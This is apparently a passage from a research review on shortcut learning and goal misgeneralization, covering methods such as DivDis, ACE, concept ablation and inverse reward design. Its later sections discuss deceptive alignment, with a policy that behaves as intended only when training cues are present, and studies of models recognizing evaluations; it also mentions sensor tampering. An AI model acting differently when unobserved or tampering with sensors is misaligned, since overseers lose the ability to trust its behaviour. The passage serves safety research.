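On the photographs of cats and dogs, PEEL found all four planted shortcuts in each of five runs, and all eight in the harder version. A simpler measure of an edit's effect, which checked only whether the predicted class changed, found nothing in three of five runs of the harder version because the remaining shortcuts kept the prediction the same. These hit rates measure success at picking shortcuts from a list that already included them.

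A second version generates its own candidates. It compares images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about with those it classifies correctly and confidently. One AI model describes both groups, and another turns the differences into hypotheses, such as "forest background". The program then tests each hypothesis by editing images.

Alavi scored the results against a list of keywords fixed in advance. The method identified the known shortcut in four of five datasets under a lenient rule and in two under a strict one. The strict rule rejected answers mostly for using plural forms, so the lenient score may be fairer. But all of these shortcuts came from public benchmarks, and the AI models may have seen descriptions of them in training. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would find a shortcut that nobody has described.

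It also produced false alarms, confirming 10 of 30 harmless edits as shortcuts in one check. A stricter comparison reduced this to zero, but Alavi introduced it after seeing the problem.

Naming a shortcut was easier than producing images without it. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Edits from a library of exact operations | Edits generated by AI |
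|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA (blond hair, linked to gender) | 44.8% | No library available | 42.8% |

The library contained the exact operations needed for each benchmark, an advantage a designer facing an unknown shortcut would not have. When AI generated the edits, only 14–43% of the accepted background edits changed the kind of background.

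Designers don't need to discover which correlates are spurious if the list of candidates is short enough to vary them all. In an experiment on judging whether one sentence follows from another, Alavi applied all 12 available kinds of rewriting. Accuracy on a difficult test set was 64.7%, compared with 62.8% when only selected kinds were applied and 59.0% with ordinary training.

### Recognizing, listing and varying a correlate

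Designers can usually recognize a correlate as spurious once someone points it out. No radiologist, for example, would defend a diagnosis based on a metal token in an X-ray. Listing the correlate before training is harder, and to vary it, designers also need a way to change it without changing the correct answer.

| Correlate | Could an expert have listed it beforehand? | Could a designer vary it and keep the correct answer? |
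|---|---|---|
| Hospital of origin | Yes | Yes, by equalizing disease rates |
| Inverted colours in one department | Probably only after examining the images | Yes, by inverting images at random |
| Watermark on cartons | Probably only after examining the images | Yes, by adding it to other pictures |
| Length of an answer | Yes | With difficulty, because extra text often changes the content |
| Agreement with the user | Yes | With difficulty, because the user may be right |

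The two correlates that were hardest to list are simple to remedy once someone knows about them. Li and colleagues added the watermark to random training pictures and retrained the network's last layer, which reduced the loss of accuracy from 25.4 to 5.8 points. The reward-model properties are easy to name but hard to remedy. A longer answer, for example, may deserve a better rating because it contains more information.

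Mistakes in varying a correlate can greatly reduce accuracy. Alavi trained a network to tell land birds from water birds, using randomly chosen backgrounds and leaving a second shortcut, a watermark, in place. Worst-group accuracy was 93.4%. It fell to 63.4% when Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other kind in 5% of the edited images but kept the old label. An audit can catch such errors. PEEL checked 50 of these swaps, found all 50 wrong and discarded them. Alavi had assembled every image in that experiment and knew which bird it contained, whereas for the AI-generated edits, other AI models had to judge whether the correct answer was still the same.

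## Can information from outside the training data replace the missing variation?

Designers who cannot vary a correlate themselves often have information beyond the labelled training data. They may have unlabelled inputs from the new setting, a pretrained model, knowledge of what the training environments left out, or the option to request a few more labels.

### Unlabelled inputs from the new setting

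Suppose every training picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so the background is tied to the animal. The developer also has unlabelled pictures from the new setting, some of which show cows on sand. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method called DivDis that uses such pictures:

1. The developer gives one network two or more output layers, called heads, which share a representation.
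2. Training makes each head predict the labels of the training pictures.
3. At the same time, training pushes the heads towards statistically independent predictions on the unlabelled pictures.
4. The developer labels a few pictures on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

The training objective is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D(f_i)$$

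Here $L$ is a head's ordinary loss on the labelled pictures. The mutual information $I$ measures how much one head's predictions on the unlabelled pictures reveal about another's. The last term keeps a head from putting every unlabelled picture in the same class.

Disagreement alone would be a poor target, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree with it on every unlabelled picture while using the same feature. Their mutual information would be ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for two classes. If cows and camels are equally common on both backgrounds, an animal head and a background head disagree on only half the pictures, but their mutual information is zero.

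Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds from which they had removed every training picture with a mismatched background. Ordinary training classified 7.0% of the worst group correctly, and DivDis classified 82.4% correctly. Training two networks separately and choosing the better one gave 36.0%, so the gain did not come merely from having two models to choose from.

The gain was much smaller for a naturally occurring shortcut, the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had sampled the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which required knowing about the shortcut beforehand.

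### How often must the new inputs separate the features?

If only 10% of the unlabelled pictures show an animal on the unexpected background, and the classes are equally common, the correct pair of heads has a mutual information of 0.37. Training can lower that mutual information by making the heads disagree on pictures where they should agree.

D-BAT, the method in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains models one after another and rewards each for disagreeing with the earlier ones on the new inputs. This works best if the spurious correlation is reversed in those inputs.

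Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested both methods on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The digit and vehicle were correlated in training. D-BAT did best when the new inputs reversed this correlation, and DivDis did best when they had no correlation. With other mixes, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. If the new inputs have the same correlation as the training data, both methods perform at chance, because there is no input on which the two predictors should disagree.

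The results also depended on the network. On two standard datasets, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed the unlabelled images. With one set of images, D-BAT reached 89.2% with a simple fully connected network and 56.7% with a convolutional one. With the other set, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the convolutional one 77.0%.

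Disagreement alone leaves too many possibilities open. With two classes, 20 new pictures have more than a million possible labellings, and a flexible enough network could produce any of them while still fitting the training data. Benoit and colleagues prove that even a large and diverse set of predictors may contain none that beats chance. Suppose two new pictures both show cows. The labellings cow–camel, camel–cow and camel–camel agree on at most one picture, so they count as diverse, but none gets more than one picture right. The methods therefore need networks that already favour sensible features, and training more predictors did not make up for a poor choice of network.

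*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for concept extrapolation (ACE) that requires less disagreement. The developer specifies a minimum share of new inputs on which the features should disagree. The algorithm selects the inputs on which the heads already disagree most, up to that share, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on them. The disagreement term does not apply to the other inputs.

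In tests on six datasets, ACE with a minimum of 10% did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the true share was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at shares of 50% or more but poorly at lower ones. A developer who does not know the share can raise the minimum until the validation loss jumps. However, Daniels and colleagues used the correct answers to set the threshold for what counts as a jump. They also warn that the heads may disagree because of features unrelated to the task.

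### Concept extrapolation in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, had already applied ACE to goal misgeneralization, when the algorithm was still proprietary. Their agent first trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end. The remaining steps used levels with the coin in random places:

1. The agent explored 50 of these levels, moving mainly right, and saved images from the first 50 time steps. It received no rewards.
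2. ACE produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
3. A person compared an image that scored highly under each candidate and chose the coin.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

The researchers then tested the agents on 50,000 different levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
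|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximizing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent scored 3.6 percentage points higher than random moves to the right, and the ACE agent scored 16.2 points higher. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin while the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall. A fairer comparison would have given another agent the same extra practice with a reward for reaching the end. But the extra practice lasted only 100,000 steps, compared with 200 million in the original training, so practice alone probably explains only a small part of the gain. Two of the five researchers worked for Aligned AI, the company developing ACE.

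The 50 unlabelled levels contained the variation that training lacked. If the coins in these levels had also been at the end, the two candidates would have fitted every image equally well, and the person would have had no basis for choosing between them. But the agent needed no rewards in these levels, and a single human choice was enough to select the goal.

Averaging the two candidates removes the need for a human to choose between them, but it works only if the agent can pursue both goals reasonably well. If the agent had to give up the coin to reach the end, averaging would not determine which goal the designer intended.

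Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on a task closer to the oversight of AI systems. An agent can tamper with sensors so that they report success after a failure, and a classifier must recognize the false reports. The sensors were always right in the trusted training data, so reported success always coincided with actual success. A method that looked for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, but ACE came within one percentage point of it on one of them. The researchers had built into ACE the knowledge that this agent never tampered after a real success.

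### Knowledge from pretraining

Many features that always occur together in a small fine-tuning dataset occur separately in the text used to pretrain a language model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on answers that all give dangerous advice in French. The pretraining text contains plenty of harmless French and dangerous English, so the model may already represent the language and the danger separately.

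Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies on this separation. The developer first identifies directions in the model's inner values that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method then removes the part of the inner values $h$ that lies along these directions:

$$h' = h - VV^\top h$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept. The method also applies the projection in the backward pass, so the gradients cannot act along these directions either. The developer uses the projection only during training.

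For example, suppose the output is $w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2$, where $h_1$ represents French and $h_2$ represents dangerous advice. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ equal 1 in every fine-tuning example, and the target output is 2. Gradient descent from zero gives $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, so the unwanted concept supplies half the output. If the method sets $h_2$ to zero during training, $w_2$ gets no gradient and $w_1$ rises to 2.

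The method effectively turns a tied feature into a constant feature equal to zero, so only weight decay can change $w_2$, as with the black border pixels in MNIST. In this example, ablation prevents fine-tuning from strengthening the unwanted concept but does not undo the model's existing reliance on it.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared their own version of concept ablation with several other methods across nine setups. In each setup, the training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the wanted trait was answering in French, which the model had to learn from reckless advice about extreme sports. The unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful behaviour that can follow from training on one narrow kind of bad advice.

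On average, concept ablation did worse than the best available trade-offs between learning the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. However, results varied greatly between setups and the confidence intervals were wide, so this is only weak evidence against the original method. Ablation may fail because the chosen directions miss part of the concept. That part is still associated with the wanted trait, so the model can learn to use it. If the directions overlap with the wanted trait, ablation also removes some of what the model should learn.

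Riché and colleagues propose a different method that uses adapters, which are small sets of additional weights:

1. The developer trains one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. The developer freezes this adapter, attaches it to the model, and trains a second adapter on the data that show both traits.
3. The developer discards the first adapter and deploys the model with the second.

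The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so training puts less pressure on the second adapter to learn it. In one test, every fine-tuning answer was in French and encoded with a cipher. The models learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the fine-tuning data contained no unencoded French words.

However, versions of the method that retained more of the wanted trait generally suppressed the unwanted one less and left more backdoors, meaning prompts that unexpectedly bring the unwanted trait back. The method also needs a separate dataset that shows the unwanted trait without the wanted one, which is the kind of example the fine-tuning data lack.

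In all these methods, somebody has to specify the unwanted concept. *Coffee* (2025), a method for fine-tuning image generators, lets the developer describe it in ordinary language. During fine-tuning, the method limits how much the similarity between the model's representations of the user's prompt and the unwanted concept can change. A language model can also propose candidates. In *UNMASK* (2026), it searches training texts for recurring patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, but its judgement of what is necessary comes from its own training.

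Pretraining may also have linked the two features, at least partly, as it did for cartons and the watermark in CLIP. To ablate the watermark feature, someone would still have to notice the association and find a direction that represents the watermark but not cartons.

### Treating the reward as uncertain

An agent can also take into account what its training left undetermined. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects only grass and dirt, and writes a reward function that favours short routes and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer forgot. If the reward function does not penalize lava, a robot that maximizes the reward function may drive straight through the lava.

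Inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $w^*$ contains the true weights of the features, $\tilde{w}$ contains the weights the designer wrote down, and $\tilde{M}$ is the training environment. $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a route $\xi$ that the robot takes in $\tilde{M}$ when it follows $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true weights.

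No route in training crosses lava, so the lava feature is always zero and its weight has no effect on the formula. The written reward function therefore provides no evidence about lava, and a wide range of lava weights remains plausible. The robot samples plausible weights and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across them.

Suppose reaching the target adds 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The direct route takes 3 steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes 7 steps.

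| Possible lava weight | Reward for the direct route | Reward for the detour |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| +5 | 12 | 3 |

A robot that takes the written weight of 0 literally goes straight through the lava. So does a robot that maximizes the average over the three possibilities, because the direct route has the higher average reward, at 7. The cautious robot takes the detour because its worst-case reward is 3, compared with 2 for the direct route.

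The same approach applies to tied features. In another experiment, two sensors always indicated the same terrain in training, but in the test, lava produced a reading like the target's on one sensor and like grass's on the other. Many ways of dividing the reward between the sensors fitted the training data equally well, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

In simulations, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that optimized the reward function as written. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. Avoiding lava under these conditions was much harder when the designer based the reward on a classifier that recognized only grass, dirt and target, because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

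The method needs a set of possible rewards that includes one reasonably close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, there might be no weighted sum that penalized lava and treated everything else correctly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible true rewards can differ from the rewards the designer can write down, but inference still needs a prior over the possible true rewards. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which route looks safest.

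### The cost of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as "a giant pot of gold" in the example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. By taking the detour, the robot scores 9 points less if the unfamiliar square in the table is worth +5, and 4 points less if the square is only red paint with a weight of 0.

The red paint is a nuisance feature, and a robot invariant to it would drive straight across. The cautious robot treats paint and lava alike because its training provided no evidence about either. Inverse reward design can therefore prevent some of the harm caused by an unvaried feature, but it does not make the robot ignore the feature.

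More evidence from the designer can reduce this caution. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each of several training environments, and the method infers the true reward from all of them. If one environment contains lava and the designer penalizes it there, that environment supplies the missing variation and makes positive lava weights less likely.

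The robot could also ask the designer follow-up questions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect to be essential for correcting misspecified rewards. In the example, the robot needs to know only whether the lava weight is above or below −4, the value at which the two routes are equally good. It does not need to ask about features on which all plausible rewards agree, or about differences that would not change its route.

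### Asking for labels where the candidates disagree

Additional labels are most useful on inputs where the candidate classifiers give different answers. If two classifiers disagree on 1% of new pictures, a developer who labels pictures at random needs 100 labels on average to find one that distinguishes them. With two classes, labeling a single picture on which the classifiers disagree is enough, because exactly one of them is right.

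For randomly chosen labels, Lee and colleagues give the number that is enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. With two heads and a 5% chance of choosing the wrong one, the formula gives 36 labels if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points and about 3,500 if they differ by 5. These numbers are sufficient, but fewer labels may be enough. When Lee and colleagues used disagreement between the heads to select which pictures to label in the digit-and-vehicle task, a single label was enough to find the better head.

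Choosing between trained predictors also takes fewer labels than training a new one. On the modified Waterbirds data, DivDis with 4 labels did better than two methods that retrained all or part of a network with 128 labels. DivDis had already used many unlabelled pictures to prepare its candidate predictors, so the comparison does not show that four labels alone are enough.

Labels can only select among the heads that training has produced. Lee and colleagues tested this with collages of four images, where each image alone predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, the best accuracy from any head was 99.4% for handwritten digits but only 53.4% for the hardest image, a photograph, where guessing would give 50%. If the photograph had been the intended feature, there would have been no good head for labels to select.

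The person must also know the right answer in the unusual case, just as minimax regret training needs a correct reward there. The person may easily choose between a coin and a wall, but could find a question about a long, technical answer much harder.

### Do these methods escape the core argument?

The core argument compares a network $f$, which may use the nuisance feature $x_2$, with a network $g$, which ignores $x_2$ but matches $f$ on every training input. The two may give different outputs on an unlabelled input with a new value of $x_2$, but the input alone does not determine which output is right. If they do differ, a correct label determines this, and the labelled input supplies the missing variation.

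Concept ablation can favour a network that ignores $x_2$ even when $x_2$ never varies in the fine-tuning data. It can do this because pretraining on an earlier dataset, where $x_2$ did vary, has already separated $x_2$ from the relevant features, and because a person or another model has identified $x_2$ as unwanted.

Inverse reward design is the only one of these approaches that needs no separating example. It keeps all the rival explanations as possibilities and adds a prior over possible rewards and a preference for safe outcomes. These assumptions determine how the agent should act without revealing whether $x_2$ is a nuisance.

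These approaches therefore do not refute the argument, but some make the missing information much easier to obtain. A developer may need one well-chosen label instead of thousands, or 50 levels without rewards instead of a new training set. But unlabelled inputs and disagreement labels help only if the developer sees a separating case before relying on the model. Inverse reward design can still make the agent cautious when a feature changes for the first time in deployment, provided the change appears in the features the agent uses to calculate its reward.

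## How far can invariance be relied on against proxy goals?

Extra labels and cautious planning would matter less if the training environments separated the intended goal from its proxies. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help a model learn the true cause of its reward and so reduce goal misgeneralization. They cite IRM and a related method but did not test the idea on their own agents.

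The suggestion has the same causal basis as invariant causal prediction. The way the reward depends on its direct causes stays the same under changes that do not act directly on the reward. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (2020) also applies invariant causal prediction to reinforcement learning.

Suppose a delivery robot has to bring each parcel to the person named on the label. In the simulator, that person always waits at the address on the label, and the door there is the only one with a doormat. If the designers move the mat to another door, leaving the parcel on the mat no longer earns a reward, but giving it to the right person still does. A reward predictor that works in both environments has to ignore the mat.

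### When would invariance lead to the intended goal?

Invariance learning can remove every proxy only if each one fails in some training environment, the reward is correct in that environment, and the learner finds the invariant solution.

Varying a feature does not always make the proxy based on it fail. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. The agent learned to follow a partner bot that knew the order. The bot sometimes dropped out partway through an episode, so its presence varied, but it always took the correct order. When the researchers replaced it with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving. The agent's developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners. Misleading partners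 might not need to be common, since placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly improved the agents trained on that game.

The reward can also be wrong in the unusual environment. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study this problem for AI systems that answer questions in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one example, a system learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern the system can learn, giving the engineer's answer earns the most reward, even when that answer is wrong. They prove that every system that maximizes its reward will then predict the engineer's verdict instead of reporting its own best guess. Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer mislabels 10% of programs at random, the correct answer still earns the reward 90% of the time.

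The delivery robot would have the same problem if a person rated its deliveries from photographs that showed only the parcel and the mat. The rater would approve parcels left on a misplaced mat, so moving the mat would reinforce the proxy.

Some proxies cannot be made to fail by any selection of training examples. Suppose a model is meant to judge whether programs are correct, and an engineer's verdicts supply the reward. "Predict the engineer's verdict" differs from "judge the code correctly" only on programs that the engineer misjudges, and on those programs the reward favours the engineer's verdict. A better check, such as running the code, could correct some of the labels, but "predict the result of the better check" would then be a possible proxy.

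The learner may miss the invariant solution even if each proxy fails in some environment where the reward is correct. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed this for IRM with too few environments.

A correct predictor of the reward would not determine what the agent pursues either. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an environment in which pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and only the light earns a reward. Because of the delay, a predictor could learn that the light causes the reward. But an agent that values pressing the button and an agent that values the light both press the button as often as they can, so training that selects agents by their behaviour cannot distinguish them.

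### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl and colleagues define this kind of problem formally. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another objective $\tilde{U}$ if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}$$

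Here $\sigma$ is a distribution of situations, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of distributions available in training. The two objectives diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ scores very badly on $U$. For example, "reach the person" and "reach the mat" are ambiguous in the original simulator and diverge once somebody moves the mat.

The lemma in Friedl and colleagues concerns training that may output any agent whose policies are optimal under all the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between $U$ and a substantially divergent $\tilde{U}$, such training may produce an agent that goal misgeneralizes. The proof constructs one:

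1. Take an agent that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ under every possible distribution, including those outside training.
2. Under the training distributions, any policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ is also optimal for $U$. The agent therefore performs perfectly in training.
3. By assumption, training may output any agent that performs perfectly there, so it may output this one.
4. Under the distribution where the objectives diverge, the agent still pursues $\tilde{U}$ competently and does very badly by the standard of $U$.

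The second step never uses the half of the definition that requires policies optimal for $U$ to be optimal for $\tilde{U}$, so the proof also works under the weaker condition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used to define non-distinguishing levels.

For the reason given earlier, adding an invariance penalty does not change the result if the penalty depends only on behaviour in training.

The word "may" in the lemma describes what the developers cannot rule out, not a probability. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if it may output either one "for all the developers know". The lemma is compatible with a learning algorithm that always happens to produce the intended goal, and with one that never does. Developers could rule out the misgeneralizing agent if they understood the algorithm's inductive bias well enough, and they might also do so by selecting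 agents by their inner workings as well as their behaviour.

The lemma also makes the idealized assumption that agents are optimal under every distribution, and it does not show whether deployment will ever include a distribution where the two goals diverge.

### The difference between training and deployment

Designers can move a doormat, but it is much harder for them to vary whether the model is in training or deployment. Any episode they use to adjust the model is by definition a training episode, so being in training is a constant feature.

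Various cues can reveal this feature, such as the unnaturally sharp images of a simulator or a fixed time limit. Let $z = 1$ when these cues are present and $z = 0$ when they are absent, and consider the policy

$$\pi(x, z) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{intended}}(x) & \text{if } z = 1 \\ \pi_{\text{other}}(x) & \text{if } z = 0 \end{cases}$$

Training scores only the first line if $z$ is 1 throughout. The second line could contain any behaviour, and the training record would still match that of a policy that behaves as intended everywhere. Pre-deployment tests have the same gap if they contain the same cues.

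In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a task with five episodes, only the first two of which are used for training. A policy that goes to the intended corner of a grid in the first two episodes and a different corner in the last three behaves the same during training as a policy that always goes to the intended corner.

Their main concern was deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal from the intended one performs well in training to avoid being modified. They argue that small differences between training and deployment need not matter for current systems, but that an advanced, deceptively aligned model might behave differently because of very subtle ones. They describe much of this analysis as speculative. Behaviour that was never scored in training can also go wrong without deception. For example, a robot might fail to read house numbers because real images are blurrier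 than the simulator's.

Language models can already recognize many evaluations when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that indicated an evaluation. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUC, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

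These results do not show that models consider the question unprompted or behave differently because of the answer. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble a company's own traffic. The benchmark also covers only evaluation and deployment, and training episodes could be easier or harder to recognize.

A model's output may reveal little about whether it has registered cues that it is being evaluated. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could use the tested models' internal activations to separate evaluation prompts from real users' prompts, yet more than 93.9% of the samples contained no mention of being evaluated. The classifier may have relied partly on differences in topic or wording between the two sets of prompts, so its success does not prove that the models represent evaluation as such.

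### Can designers vary the cues?

One reply is that designers can vary each cue like any other feature. They can blur the simulator's images, change the time limit and mix real recordings into the training data. Training then scores a policy under both values of the cue and can correct bad behavior under either.

The designers also have to vary the cues in combination. Suppose there are ten cues, each with one value typical of training and one typical of deployment. If the designers change one cue at a time, they never produce an episode in which all ten have their deployment values. If they draw each cue's value independently and with equal probability, this combination occurs once in 1,024 episodes on average. With 30 cues, it would occur about once in a billion episodes.

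Designers can also overlook a cue. Williams and colleagues proposed in 2025, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that developers build realistic tests from real conversations by replacing the last reply with one from the model under test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model wrote the original conversation affected how likely the judging models were to call the conversation an evaluation, even after the researchers had replaced the last nine messages. A developer who had checked only the topic and wording of the user's requests would have missed this cue.

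Some differences between training and deployment cannot be removed without limiting what the system can do. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system intended for new problems will meet situations that training did not contain. Even running for longer or accumulating more memories makes deployment different from training.

Deployment can also differ from training because the wider world changes. In a hypothetical example from Shah and colleagues, an AI assistant learns to arrange meetings for a user who always sees her friends in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, she wants video calls, but the assistant keeps booking restaurants. Its training never included a pandemic, and few designers would have thought to vary that condition.

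Making deployment look like training also leaves the model's goal unchanged. A deceptively aligned model might keep behaving well as long as it could not tell deployment from training, but Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a patch because the underlying problem is the wrong goal.

### Can training continue after deployment?

Another reply is to continue training on data from deployment. If the delivery robot leaves a parcel on the wrong doormat, the customer's complaint can become a training example. Training then scores behaviour in deployment too, including behaviour that depends on cues nobody had listed.

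But an agent that keeps learning is corrected only after it has made the mistake. Shah and colleagues trained an agent continuously, with no separate test phase or resets, and rewarded it for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting better always helped it, so its experience fitted both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably".

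Once the agent became competent, it usually cut down every tree. It then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still drove the trees extinct, and there was no way to recover.

Continued training is therefore better suited to mistakes that people can notice and reverse. An agent that remains uncertain about its goal and asks before acting might avoid some of the other mistakes. Continued training also requires the developer to provide a correct reward in deployment, where no simulator supplies one, and deliveries that nobody checks remain unscored.

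### What can a developer claim after invariance training?

Invariance training, followed by suitable tests, can support the claim that a system's behaviour does not depend on named factors within the ranges tested. For the delivery robot, these factors might be light from dusk to noon, ten door colours and the position of the doormat. The developer runs 300 deliveries on real streets and repeats each with one factor changed. The robot may adjust its movements to the light, so the developer compares only its destinations.

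Suppose the destination is the same in all 300 pairs. If changing the factor altered the destination 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no change in 300 pairs would be only about 5%. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%, provided that future deliveries resemble the sampled ones.

A test sample may miss conditions that are common in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) analyses models that behave like a safe model except under a condition that is rare in testing. If such a condition occurs in one in 10,000 test deliveries, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing it.

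Invariance methods are meant to work beyond the tested range. Arjovsky and colleagues want a predictor that performs well in many unseen but related environments. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* predicts low risk in new environments that have the same causal structure as the training set. Tests on familiar streets cannot establish that an unfamiliar street shares that structure.

Even a small step outside the tested range can change the result. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating sums such as x + y − 3 by first getting the unknown values from the user. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, its output included needless questions such as "What's 6?" before the answer. Successful tests with one, two and three unknowns would therefore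 not have justified claiming that the model also worked correctly with none.

The claim that the robot has the intended goal is much stronger, because it implies that the robot will try to bring the parcel to the named person even in situations unlike any of the tests. If the recipient came out to meet the robot at the garden gate, a robot with the intended goal would hand over the parcel, but one that had learned to go to the address on the label would drive past them to the door. In all 300 pairs, the recipient was waiting at that address, so both robots would have passed the tests.

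*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares this limit to software testing, where a test shows that a program meets its specification only on the paths it exercises. The developer could add deliveries in which the recipient waits at the gate, and train the robot on them if it fails. The claim could then cover recipients who come out to meet the robot, but not those who have moved to another address.
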